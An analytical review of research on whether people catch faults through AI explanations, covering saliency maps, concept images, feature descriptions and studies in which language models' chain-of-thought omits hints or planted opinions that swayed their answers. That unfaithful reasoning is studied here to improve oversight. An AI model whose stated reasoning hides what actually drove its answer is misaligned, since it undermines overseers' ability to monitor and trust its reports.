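Other kinds of explanation had similar trouble. With TCAV, a concept-based method, the reviewer chooses a concept, collects images that contain it, and gets a score for how strongly the model's prediction of a class depends on it. These scores revealed the tag and the stripe when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur. When the researchers tested only ordinary concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, the faulty and sound models had similar scores.

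Another method ranks training images by how much they influenced a prediction. It could expose a signal only if the reviewer started from an image that contained it. The researchers also tried a tool that finds candidate concepts by cutting images into segments. It isolated the tag in 25% of examples and did not work for the stripe or the blur.

### Maps that mark the tag when the model ignores it

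A saliency map can also mark a tag that the model doesn't use. Adebayo and colleagues tested for this with a variant of the false-alarm measure, which compares a sound model's map with the ideal map that marks only the tag. The results are discouraging when compared with the known-signal scores.

| Task | Faulty model's similarity to a tag-only map | Sound model's similarity to a tag-only map |
|---|---|---|
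| Hand X-rays | 0.65–0.81 | 0.46–0.61 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.47–0.76 | 0.41–0.63 |
| Dog breeds | 0.71–0.88 | 0.73–0.81 |

For dog breeds, the two kinds of model are almost impossible to tell apart. A reviewer who flagged every map that seemed to mark the tag would catch the faulty models but also flag most of the sound ones. The title of *Feature salience* (2026) suggests a reason: these explanations depend on how much a feature stands out, not on how informative it is for the task. The paper's experiments used watermarks and differences in lightness.

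### Whether the cause-for-concern scores support the paper's reading

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the cause-for-concern measure that saliency maps don't reveal a model's reliance on a tag or stripe when the reviewer sees only images without it. Their own table fits this conclusion poorly, because with three of the four methods, the faulty model's maps looked quite different from the sound model's, even on ordinary images. The tag scores for those methods were between 0.32 and 0.42, which is roughly "weak" similarity on their scale. Only the fourth method, Guided Backpropagation, produced maps that looked much alike, with scores of 0.64 to 0.75.

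The conclusion may still be right. But two sound models could also produce different maps only because their training started from different random values, and without a score for such a pair, nobody can say how much of the difference comes from the fault. A reviewer also normally has only one model to look at, so they can't see that its map differs from a sound model's.

### Two hundred people judge a dog-breed classifier

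The researchers then asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a model for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned only some of them that the model might rely on spurious signals. Participants saw one of three kinds of explanation or only the model's predictions. The table gives the median recommendations.

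| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the faulty model, giving it a median rating of 2. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that without a warning none of the explanations was effective. That is a little too strong, because the explanations did make people less keen on the faulty model, though not enough to reject it. People who had an explanation but no warning gave it a 3, while people with no explanation gave it a 4, and Adebayo and colleagues mark the result as statistically significant for all three explanations.

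It is also unclear whether the warning helped people tell the models apart. Without it, people with concept scores gave the sound model a median rating of 4 and the faulty one a 3. With it, the medians were 3 and 2, so the gap stayed the same. The warning seems to have made this group more suspicious of both models, which in signal detection terms is a change in criterion, not discriminability, but medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this. In the group with a warning and no explanation, the faulty model was rated higher than the sound one.

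The study can't show whether people overlook a faint signal more often than an obvious one. The appendix breaks participants down by gender and experience but doesn't state which signals they saw. The introduction describes concept scores as successful "for visible spurious signals", so at least some participants presumably saw the tag or the stripe. The paper also calls the participants practitioners, but only 51 of the 200 were machine-learning researchers or practitioners, and 52 were unfamiliar with the field.

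The rating task came from *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, a 2020 paper by several of the same researchers. In *Towards Effective Tools for Debugging Machine Learning Models*, Adebayo (2022) describes a dog-breed study of this type in which participants also gave reasons for their ratings. The options included that the explanation highlighted the part of the image they expected, and that it didn't. A reviewer who judges this way will catch a spurious signal only if the highlighted area surprises them and they count that against the model.

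### Information in the maps that people can't see

Later in 2022, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues objected in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that the three measures have no baseline and use different scales for different kinds of explanation. They used artificial saliency maps for a toy task, telling hearts from ovals, with a stripe as the spurious signal. Some maps marked exactly what they should have, and others were random noise. The known-signal and cause-for-concern measures barely separated the two, so they are not much use for judging real explanations. The perfect maps scored 1.000 on the known-signal measure and the noise scored 0.965. On the cause-for-concern measure, the scores were 0.991 and 0.996.

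Cardozo and colleagues proposed a different test. They used three signals: a small square, a stripe and random noise over the whole image. For each signal, they trained 100 faulty models and 100 sound ones. They then trained a classifier to tell from a single explanation which kind of model it came from, and tested it on explanations from 60 held-out models. An accuracy of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

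| Explanation | Accuracy on flat shapes | Accuracy on 3D shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | 0.72–0.83 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Influential training images | 0.80–0.89 | 0.68–0.87 |
| Concept predictions | 0.71–0.74 | 0.57–0.72 |

The explanations contained information about the fault. With the 3D shapes, the classifier told faulty models' maps from sound models' maps at least 98% of the time, even for images that had no signal and belonged to an unaffected class. Yet the old cause-for-concern measure scored the saliency maps in this task at 0.81 to 0.85, which on Adebayo and colleagues' scale means that the two kinds of map looked very similar.

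This rebuts the measures more than the conclusion about reviewers. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing obvious in those same maps that a person could use. They had also trained their classifier on a large set of labelled explanations from models with the same fault, so the signal was hardly unknown to it. A reviewer with one model and no labelled examples is in a much worse position. Despite their opposing titles, both papers leave open the possibility that an explanation contains evidence of a fault that people can't see.

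Their results on the noise signal also suggest that spreading a signal across an image doesn't always hide it. With flat shapes, accuracy from saliency maps fell from at least 0.80 for the square and stripe to 0.72 for the noise, but with 3D shapes it stayed at 0.99.

More recent methods try to make hidden signals visible. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) used a classifier that had learned to recognise sheep by a patch in the training photographs and often mistook a sheep without the patch for a cow. A saliency map of a misclassified sheep photograph can't mark the patch, because the photograph doesn't contain it. The new method traces the mistake to the training images, where the patch appears. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) addresses models whose spurious signals vary between images and appear in only some.

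Other researchers alter an image until the model changes its answer, so the alteration reveals what the model relied on. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) notes that these alterations must not be too subtle. All of these methods can help show reviewers the decisive cue, but reviewers still have to recognise it as a fault.

### Seeing a repeated background and not minding it

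In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing tested whether people recognise telling evidence that is easy to overlook. Their simulated AI judged whether a person near railway tracks was in danger. It explained each decision by showing five other images that supposedly activated it similarly.

These five images share the features of the classified photograph that the AI relied on and vary in the features it ignored. If the people in all five are the same distance from the tracks, this suggests that the AI took distance into account, as it should. An identical background in all five suggests that it took the background into account, which is a problem because it might then fail somewhere else.

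Each of the 59 participants judged 128 cases. For each, they first decided whether the AI was right, then saw the five images and rated from 0 to 100 how well the AI had done its job. The researchers varied four features independently. "Same" meant all five images matched the photograph, and "varied" meant only two or three did.

| Feature | Rating when same | Rating when varied | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
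| Distance to the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 | 11.6 |
| Direction the person faced | 58.4 | 50.2 | 8.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 | 6.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 | 1.4 |

People correctly preferred an AI that kept track of distance, direction and action. They gave slightly lower ratings when the background varied, although the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10). If they had understood what a repeated background implied, they would have given higher ratings when it varied.

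An average near zero could hide two groups with opposite views, so the researchers looked for individuals whose ratings differed by at least five points. Forty people showed no such difference, 14 preferred the same background and five preferred varied ones.

Poor visibility can't be the whole explanation, because the backgrounds repeated exactly and an instruction video had warned participants that concept images could be too similar to the original. The video used dog recognition as an example and explained that an AI with this problem might not cope with other images.

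There is also some evidence that people noticed the backgrounds. When the distance varied, they gave higher ratings if the background stayed the same (p = 0.010), even though an AI that tracks the background but not the distance has probably learned a shortcut. When distance, direction and action all matched, the background made no difference to the ratings. The more complicated interactions that the researchers report are only just significant, so the exact pattern may not be reliable.

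Müller and Klausing did not ask participants whether they had noticed the repetition. Some may have looked only at the person in each picture. In earlier studies where concept-based explanations did help people find a bias, the images typically isolated one feature, such as a watermark on an X-ray. The background behind a person near a railway is easier to ignore, even when it is the same every time. In practice, repetition would also be less obvious, because an AI might show only rural scenes or only sunny days without any two pictures looking identical.

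### Judging the scene instead of the model

Müller and Klausing suggest that participants answered an easier question than the one they were asked. They may have considered whether the features in the pictures mattered to the danger, rather than what the AI relied on. Varied distances would then have looked bad because distance matters a great deal to the danger, and participants would have ignored the background because it doesn't. But a reviewer should be worried when the AI appears to use a feature that doesn't matter to the danger.

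In an earlier study that fits this account, *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, Müller (2025) had 33 people rate a similar railway AI, again with five images per explanation. The study compared two kinds of mismatch between the classified photograph and those images, with very different implications. For a photograph of someone walking on the tracks, images of people doing various things there suggest that the AI responds to the general concept of being on the tracks, while images that all show people standing there suggest that it has misidentified the action.

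| Concept images | Example for a person walking on the tracks | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Precise match | People walking on the tracks | 62.8 |
| Generalisation | People doing various things on the tracks | 54.8 |
| Wrong action | People standing on the tracks | 56.6 |
| Wrong relation to the tracks | People walking in various places | 39.9 |
| Irrelevant | People in blue jeans | 31.9 |

Müller expected people to rate the generalisation as highly as the precise match and above the wrong action. Instead, they rated it lower, about the same as the systematic mistake. They gave much lower ratings when the images no longer showed the relation to the tracks that makes the scene dangerous.

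Participants also described in writing what the AI had seen, and their descriptions suggest that not everyone noticed the differences. For the wrong-action images, only 35% of the descriptions mentioned an action, so some people may have missed the mistake, while others noticed it and didn't care. The irrelevant images had only a surface feature in common, such as clothing, and 42% of the descriptions mentioned such a feature. People gave these explanations low ratings, which might be enough to reject a model. But they often didn't name what the AI had apparently relied on, and fixing a model requires knowing that.

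The AI's verdict affected ratings even more than the images did. On average, people rated irrelevant explanations 44 to 50 points when they agreed with the verdict, but precise explanations only 33 to 41 when they disagreed. This resembles the link between agreement and trust in Park and colleagues' study, though here the instructions allowed participants to consider whether the verdict was correct.

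A study of an AI that only detects people further supports the idea that people judge the scene. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), Müller told participants that the system could not assess danger, but they still rated it lower when the people it missed were in danger. Their written explanations would not have revealed this, because they mostly referred to whether the AI had detected people. Across three experiments, participants mentioned correct detections in 62.5% to 75.8% of trials.

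### What the railway ratings leave open

None of the railway studies measured error detection directly. Participants rated how well the AI had done its job and did not report faults, so a detection rate or false-alarm rate can't be calculated from the ratings. Someone could notice the repeated background, see it as a weakness and still give a good rating because the verdict was correct. The AI and its explanations were simulated, and the participants were novices. Railway safety staff or AI specialists might respond differently.

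It is also less clear than it seems that people were wrong to accept the background. Müller and Klausing treat it as irrelevant because all of their photographs came from one railway testing facility and the backgrounds differed only superficially. But they acknowledge that on a real railway the surroundings help to predict danger and that train drivers use them, so a participant could reasonably think an AI should pay attention to them too. The warning about excessive similarity weakens this excuse, but the study has no condition in which the repeated feature could not matter.

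No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied how visible a decisive cue is while keeping the rest of the explanation the same. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) comes closest. It argues for varying the correctness of explanations in controlled steps, using a task that people can't do without the explanations. It cites an earlier study in which people often succeeded even though the heat maps marked the wrong places, probably because they could recognise the objects themselves. An experiment on visibility would also need a task that people can't do without the explanation.

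A study could show the same spurious signal at several levels of contrast, in explanations from both faulty and sound models. Participants would first write down what the AI seemed to be using, then decide whether that was a fault. If they stopped naming the signal as it became fainter, they were failing to see it. If they named it but approved the model anyway, making the signal more visible would not have helped them.

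## When the explanation does not mention what moved the model

In most of the examples so far, a careful enough reviewer could have found the fault by studying the explanation and the case together. Some faults can't be found this way, because an explanation can be consistent, true and sufficient to support the model's answer even though something else led the model to it. The decisive evidence is then the model's behaviour, such as the answer it gives when someone removes that influence.

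*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) gives an example in which Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, answered a multiple-choice algebra problem. The model wrongly chose option E when it was given the problem alone. When the prompt included a hint that the answer was B, which was correct, it wrote a coherent derivation of B and never mentioned the hint. A reader who checked the derivation line by line would find nothing to object to. Reviewers would flag such explanations no more often than faithful ones, so their d′ would be zero however long they spent.

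A single pair of runs is weak evidence that the hint mattered, though. The model picks its words partly at random, so it may solve a problem on one attempt that it failed on another. Angdembay and colleagues collected problems that a model had failed alone and then solved with a hint it did not mention. When they posed those problems once more without the hint, the model solved 59% of them. Researchers can show that hints change answers across a set of questions, but they usually cannot show that a hint produced a particular text.

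*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) sorts unfaithful reasoning texts by how someone could detect them. A reader can spot inconsistent steps, but for some coherent texts, the paper lists access to the model's internals as the only way to detect the fault. That is a little too strict, because an experimenter can also rerun the model without the suspected influence, although this works only for influences the experimenter has thought of.

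### A planted opinion that models rarely mention

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, measured how often models mention an influence that the experimenter introduced. The study used 2,116 multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Each model answered every question with and without the preceding sentence "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)", where X was always a wrong option. The difference in how often the model chose X measures the sentence's effect. The model then had to complete a line that asked why it had chosen X and ended in "Because".

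| Model | Rise in choosing the wrong option X | Explanations crediting the opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 points | 1.75% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 points | 0.43% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 points | 6.43% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 29.7 points | 1.37% |

In three models, the opinion raised the rate of choosing the wrong option by 64 to 68 percentage points, from about 22%. Explanations credited the opinion at most 1.8% of the time in three of the four models, and 6.4% of the time in Qwen3-8B. The 6.4% overstates how often Qwen3-8B's explanations disclosed the opinion's influence, because they mentioned the opinion 16.7% of the time when the answer went against it and only 3.1% of the time when the answer followed it.

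Eftekharizadeh cut the explanations off after 48 tokens, or roughly 35 words, and longer ones might have mentioned the opinion. A search through all 8,464 explanations turned up eight mentions that the automatic count had missed, seven of them because the text stopped just before naming the expert. The models were small, and the Qwen models ran with step-by-step thinking turned off. On questions where a model had resisted the opinion, it had to justify an answer it had not chosen.

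A reviewer could still reject many of these answers, because X was always wrong and an argument for a wrong option usually has a flaw. But they would not learn what caused the wrong answer. When a hint points to the right answer, as in the algebra problem, the argument may have no flaw.

Someone who could see the planted sentence might guess that it caused the model's answer, but would sometimes be wrong. With Qwen3-1.7B, about 90 of every 100 answers matched the opinion, and about 22 would probably have matched without it. So the opinion made no difference to roughly a quarter of the matching answers, and the explanations give almost no indication of which ones.

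Experiments of this kind go back to 2023, when Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts, for instance by making the positions of the correct answers in worked examples follow a pattern. *Lie to Me* (2026) says these features systematically influenced models that never mentioned them in their reasoning. The models included GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, which are long obsolete. Eftekharizadeh also cites a 2025 paper by Chen, Benton and colleagues, in which newer reasoning models mentioned the hints they had used in only a minority of cases.

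Models also leave out influences that nobody planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes reasoning texts that gave no false reason but omitted important parts of the decision, so nobody could have predicted the model's action from them. The paper gives individual examples and leaves a systematic study for later.

### Whether silence makes an explanation unfaithful

The usual hint test counts a reasoning text as unfaithful if the hint changes the model's answer and the text doesn't mention the hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that such a text can still be faithful. For example, a hint might steer the model towards an argument that it then actually follows to its answer. Angdembay and colleagues cite evidence that unmentioned hints do act through the reasoning text. If so, the text is incomplete, but what it reports may be true. A reviewer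 still can't tell from it whether the model would give the same answer without the hint.

A similar doubt applies to explanations that a model writes after answering. If the explanation doesn't mention the opinion, the model may have written it without using the opinion, or the opinion may have influenced the text without appearing in it. Reading the text can't show which happened, so Eftekharizadeh examined the models' internals.

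A simple calculation on each model's internal state could recover with high accuracy which option the opinion had named. Eftekharizadeh erased that information and measured how far the start of the explanation shifted, as a share of the shift caused by changing the opinion itself. The largest effect, in Llama-3.2-3B, was 0.28%. A control edit, based on the same calculation with scrambled labels, produced 61% to 76% of that effect, so most of it was probably unrelated to which option the opinion named.

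Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the experiments did not establish a link, since the opinion could have influenced the explanation by a route that the edits did not touch. Llama-3.2-1B passed the test on one measure, but there the edit was roughly three to twelve times as large as the control edits, which could explain the result. Examining a model's internals does not yet reliably answer the questions that remain after reading its explanation.

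### Experts who judge faithfulness by reading

For *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), experts read reasoning texts from four models and labelled each text as faithful or unfaithful. Their final agreement was high, with a kappa between 0.81 and 0.97, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But they could agree and still be wrong, because all of them are likely to call a coherent text faithful even if it leaves out a hint that influenced the model.

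The labels also depend heavily on whether the model's answer was right. In the data that Angdembay and colleagues analysed, annotators called the reasoning unfaithful for 45% of wrong answers and 14% of right ones. Wrong answers may come with more unfaithful reasoning. But Angdembay and colleagues acknowledge that the annotators could probably see which answers were wrong, and this may have made them more suspicious of the reasoning.

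An AI judge, GPT-4o mini, scored the same texts without being given the correct answers. Its scores separated faithful from unfaithful texts fairly well among right answers (an area under the curve of 0.83) and less well among wrong ones (0.68). The scores were measured against the annotators' labels, so this shows that the judge and the annotators responded to similar signs, but not that either had found what influenced the model's answers.

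### Eighty graduates guess which sentences mattered

People who read a model's reasoning usually form an idea of how the model got from one sentence to the next. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether these ideas match what the model does. They had the models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B solve 15 grade-school maths problems. To test whether one sentence influenced a later one, they deleted the earlier sentence, kept all the others and had the model write the later sentence again.

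The researchers set the models to choose the most likely next word every time, so that only the deletion could change the result. Another model rated how similar the new sentence was to the original on a ten-point scale. A rating of 2 or less meant the deleted sentence had influenced the later one, and a rating of 8 or more meant it hadn't. The researchers set aside the cases in between. They checked 200 sentences by hand and found no mistakes in the ratings.

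They turned the results into 50 multiple-choice questions. Each question showed a problem, the model's reasoning up to a target sentence, and four marked sentences from that reasoning. Deleting one of the four would change the target sentence, and participants had to say which. As a clue, they saw how the target sentence would begin after the deletion. Eighty people with English as their first language and at least a bachelor's degree answered all 50 questions, and the best scorers earned a bonus.

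Participants got 29% of the questions right on average, where guessing would give 25%. The best participant reached 48% and the worst 12%. People with a STEM background scored 28% and the others 30%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants spent an average of 52 seconds on a question and were no more accurate when they took longer.

The average combines very different scores for the two models. People scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning but only 20.9% on Qwen3-32B's. The Qwen score is below chance, so people can't simply have been guessing and must have been drawn to sentences that made no difference. Still, the test had only about 25 questions per model, so a handful of unusual ones could account for much of the gap.

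Pooling people's answers did not help much. On 25 of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence. Their choice was right 42% of the time according to the paper's abstract and 40% according to its body. The 40% figure fits better, since it equals ten out of 25 and no whole number out of 25 gives 42%.

Nobody in this study saw a flawed explanation, so the study doesn't measure how often people detect flaws. Levy and colleagues treat the task as a minimum requirement for using reasoning text as an explanation. If readers can't tell which sentences the model relied on, their conclusions about its strategy may also be wrong.

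### What the deletion test counts as influence

One of the questions concerns James, who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." These are the four marked sentences, two of them in paraphrase:

- **A:** "Okay, let's see. James is doing sprints, right?"
- **B:** A restatement of the problem, including the length of each sprint.
- **C:** "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
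- **D:** A remark about first understanding the components.

The correct answer is sentence C, although sentence B looks like the source of the 60 metres. Without C, the model begins the target sentence with "So first, maybe I should find".

Deleting B has little effect, probably because the problem also gives the length of a sprint and the model can get the number there. If either copy of a fact is enough, a test that deletes one copy at a time counts neither as an influence, even though the model needs at least one of them. Deleting C removes no information about James. It changes what the model writes next, but probably not its final answer of 540 metres. Someone who chose B misjudged the effect of the deletion, but may have been right that the model needed the fact in B.

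Filler phrases can have effects that are hard to guess. In a question about the price of drinking glasses, the target sentence is "Wait, is that right?" At least half of the participants thought that a sentence calculating the discounted price had prompted this check. The crucial sentence was "Okay, let's see", 17 sentences earlier. Without it, the model went straight on to state the total cost. This influence could matter to someone who wants to know when a model checks its work, but it doesn't show where the model got its numbers.

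Repetition doesn't explain every surprising answer. In a question about sheep, the crucial sentence was "Seattle has 20 sheep", although the problem and an earlier sentence both gave the same number. Most participants chose another repeated fact instead.

Levy and colleagues told participants to choose the sentence whose removal would change the target, and the clue showed what the change would be. The low scores are therefore good evidence that people can't predict the effect of a deletion by reading, but weaker evidence that they misjudge which facts a model uses. To test the second claim, researchers could change 60 metres to 80 everywhere it appears before the target sentence and see whether the model then writes 80.

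Deletion tests that look at the final answer have a related problem. Angdembay and colleagues examined a score that removes each step in turn and averages how much the probability of the model's answer changes:

score = (1/T) Σ |P(answer | all steps) − P(answer | all steps except step i)|

The sum runs over all T steps. A high score should indicate faithful reasoning, because it means the answer depends on the stated steps. But among correct answers, the average score was 0.230 for texts that annotators had labelled faithful and 0.405 for those they considered after-the-fact justifications.

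Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model which really solved a problem can work out a deleted step again, so losing the step hardly matters. The score also ran in the wrong direction for texts that models wrote using a hint they did not mention, where the labels did not come from annotators. But the researchers compared those texts with ones about problems the models could already solve, so this result supports their explanation, though it is not fully independent evidence for it.

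### Descriptions that fit every example on the screen

Reviewers of feature descriptions can also lack the evidence they need. They usually compare a description with the inputs that activated the unit most strongly. The evidence against the description may be among the inputs that did not activate the unit, which reviewers don't see.

Suppose a unit responds only to sentences about chess, but its description is "board games". In a collection of 10,000 sentences, 200 are about board games, and 50 of those are about chess. A reviewer sees the 20 sentences that activated the unit most strongly. All 20 are about chess, which is a board game, so the description looks perfect. But it wrongly predicts that the unit will respond to the 150 sentences about other board games.

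The reviewer may notice that all 20 sentences mention chess. But the unit might also respond less strongly to other games, and then the explanation "board games" would be right. Sentences about those games would show whether the unit responds to them, but none are on the screen.

This kind of check measures recall, the share of the unit's activity that the description covers, which is 100% here. It does not measure precision, the share of the sentences fitting the description that activate the unit, which is 25%. A comparison across all 10,000 sentences reveals this problem. If the unit is either on or off, its activity has a correlation of about 0.50 with "board games" and 1 with "chess".

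Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, criticise earlier studies for showing raters only the strongest activations. In their own study, raters had the simpler task of marking which images in a batch fitted a description. The researchers then correlated these labels with the neuron's activity, so the raters never had to judge the description itself.

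A random batch of images would often contain no example of a rare concept. The researchers therefore favoured images likely to be informative, based on the neuron's activity and an AI model's estimate of whether the concept was present. They corrected for this selection when they calculated the correlation. With 90 images per description and two raters per image, each description cost $0.72 to evaluate. The study covered 1,000 descriptions that five automatic methods generated for neurons in two image classifiers.

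The best method reached an average correlation of about 0.19, and the other four were between 0.12 and 0.16. The raters were wrong about 13% of the time, which probably explains part of why the correlations were so low. If a concept appears in 100 of 10,000 images, raters with that error rate would wrongly mark it as present in about 1,290 of the other 9,900. Weighing each rating against how likely the concept was to be present reduced the problem, but the correlations stayed low.

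Methods that used large language models did no better overall than simpler ones. Oikarinen and colleagues suspect this is partly because the language-model methods work only from the strongest activations and so produce descriptions that are too narrow. A reviewer who sees only those activations would miss the error too. If the unit in the example did respond weakly to other board games, "chess" would fit all 20 sentences on the screen and still be incomplete.

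A description can fit every input that activates a unit and still omit the unit's effect on the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) discusses a unit that responds mainly to sentences about competition in business and finance. When active, the unit makes the language model more likely to write about war, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". A reviewer who saw only the business sentences would have no reason to add war to the description.

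Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same gap across several language models. Descriptions based on activating inputs were usually better at capturing what activates a unit, but generally worse at matching the text a model wrote when the researchers amplified that unit. Combining both kinds of evidence worked best overall.

### A fault that appeared only in a pair

Sometimes the evidence missing from an explanation is the behavior of another unit. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a tool for reviewing feature descriptions and tried it with three interpretability researchers on 16,384 units from the language model Gemma-2-9b. One researcher compared unit 13143, which responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", with unit 13256, which responded only to "state". From the comparison, the researcher saw that unit 13143 seemed to cover every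 word beginning with "sta" except "state", and concluded that the model's units had split one pattern at an arbitrary point.

Kim and colleagues consider the description of each unit faithful on its own. That is fair for unit 13256, described as "references to 'state'". But for unit 13143, "words beginning with 'sta'" would be slightly too broad, for the same reason as "board games" in the chess example. The one counterexample, "state", never appears among the unit's activating examples, so a reviewer would need to look at the other unit to find it.

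The 16,384 units form about 134 million pairs, too many for anyone to compare. The tool therefore selects pairs whose directions in the model's internal space are similar. Reviewers can lower the similarity threshold to see more pairs, but they would miss a fault between two units whose similarity is still below it.

The researchers' judgements were useful but not very reliable. Kim and colleagues compared them with reference labels that one author had assigned with help from an AI model. The three researchers' hand-assigned labels scored between 0.60 and 0.65, on a scale where 1 is perfect and rare faults count as much as common ones. With the tool, the researchers identified 67% to 87% of the units that responded to no coherent pattern, while a rule based on automatic scores identified 10% and passed most of the rest as well explained.

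The order in which people read the evidence may also have mattered. One researcher read a ready-made summary of each unit before its activating examples. For a unit with the summary "missing", this researcher searched the examples for that idea, found few matches and rejected the description. The researcher later noticed phrases such as "citation omitted" and reversed the decision. The same thing happened with two other units. The two researchers who read the examples first did not have this problem, though three people are too few to establish a pattern.

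Another of the researchers said that "surface-level patterns were easier to overlook than semantic ones". Someone who looks for a shared meaning in "station", "static" and "Stanford" won't find one, and may decide that the unit responds to nothing in particular, even though all three words begin with "sta".

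## How the format of the explanation changes what reviewers catch

A new format can make the decisive cue easier to check, or it can only make the AI's answer more persuasive. Easier checking helps people tell right answers from wrong ones, which raises d′. If the format is only more persuasive, people accept more of the AI's answers whether they are right or wrong, which is a change in criterion. Overall accuracy can hide this difference, so acceptance rates need to be measured separately for right and wrong answers.

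### The cost of a check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people overrely on AI when they decide that checking it isn't worth the effort. Checking an explanation often takes about as much work as doing the task alone, and many people then skip the check and trust the AI.

They don't give a formula, but a simple one captures the idea. A reviewer checks when

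p × d × B > C

Here p is the reviewer's estimate of the chance that the AI is wrong, d is the chance that a check would reveal the error, B is the benefit of catching it, and C is the cost of checking.

Suppose a reviewer expects the AI to be wrong 20% of the time and earns 50 cents for catching an error. A check that reveals 90% of errors is then worth 9 cents. If the cue is faint and the check reveals only half of the errors, it is worth 5 cents and probably takes longer. Inconspicuous cues should therefore make people check less often and catch fewer errors when they do. A persuasive format instead lowers the error rate the reviewer expects. If fluent wording convinces the reviewer that the AI is wrong only 5% of the time, even a check that reveals 90% of errors is worth just over 2 cents.

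Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people, who had to work out which of four exits a maze led to. An AI that was right 80% of the time suggested an exit. Whenever it was wrong, its path went through a wall, so crossing a wall was the decisive sign of an error.

When people saw only the AI's answer, they accepted more wrong answers in medium mazes than in easy ones. Highlighting the AI's path on the maze made no clear difference in easy or medium mazes. In the hardest mazes, where highlighting saved the most work, it led people to accept fewer wrong answers. Their overall accuracy also rose there, so they weren't just rejecting more of the AI's answers, right or wrong. Written directions ("left, up, right") did not help at any difficulty. They contained the same kind of error as the highlighted path, but readers had to trace every step on the maze to find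 it. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they were offered a larger bonus for answering correctly.

The researchers then made the crossing more visible by turning the path blue after it went through a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer, but each saw only about three wrong answers, so the true rate may not be zero. The bigger problem with applying this result elsewhere is that a program that can turn the path blue has already detected that the path is illegal and could simply reject the answer. The plain highlighted path is more like a real explanation. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos acknowledges that developers have few methods for producing explanations that take much less work to check than doing the task itself.

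In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer. They list 29 results from earlier studies and judge that the explanations allowed verification in five. In all five, people working with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people working with the AI also outperformed both when they saw just the AI's answer and its confidence.

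The split is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the studies after their results were known. Their categories also leave room for judgement. For example, they count written rationales for multiple-choice questions as allowing verification in two interactive studies, but not in a non-interactive study that used long documents.

One of Fok and Weld's hypothetical cases involves an omission. An AI has to say which of three exits is closest, and it explains its choice by drawing a path to that exit. The path may be legal, but it doesn't show that the other exits are further away. They predict that the explanation would help only if it showed the shortest path to each exit.

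Their argument is about checking an answer, and they consider faithfulness much less important for a single decision. That is reasonable for someone who only needs the correct answer. But their argument doesn't help a reviewer who wants to know what led the model to its answer, because a derivation can prove an answer correct without revealing that the model took it from a hint.

### Feature weights and similar cases

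Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, compared two explanation formats with 26 people, most of whom had experience with machine learning. Half predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 from details such as age and occupation. The others guessed a person's profession from an online biography. Everyone judged 16 cases alone, then again with help from a simple model that was right on ten.

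For half the cases, a chart or coloured words showed how much each feature contributed to the AI's answer. For the rest, participants saw the two most similar cases from the training data, with the AI's answer and the true answer for each. The table combines the paper's counts for the two tasks.

| Format | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Feature weights | 114 of 130 (88%) | 16 of 78 (21%) |
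| Similar cases | 114 of 130 (88%) | 34 of 78 (44%) |

Showing people similar cases helped them resist the AI's wrong answers without making them reject more right ones. But when the same people worked alone, they had also been correct on 44% of the cases the AI got wrong, so the similar cases mostly avoided the harm that came with feature weights.

The advantage also came largely from one conspicuous cue. In 23 of the 78 decisions with a wrong AI answer, the AI had got both similar cases wrong too, which was obvious because the true answers appeared beside its own. People were correct in 20 of those 23 decisions. In the other 55, they were correct only 14 times (25%), hardly better than with feature weights. The cue was unusually reliable, because it never appeared when the AI was right.

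These numbers are small, and Chen and colleagues call their statistical analysis exploratory. The cases where the AI got both neighbours wrong may also have been easier for people in other ways. Still, the results give little reason to think that showing people similar cases helps when the warning is easy to miss.

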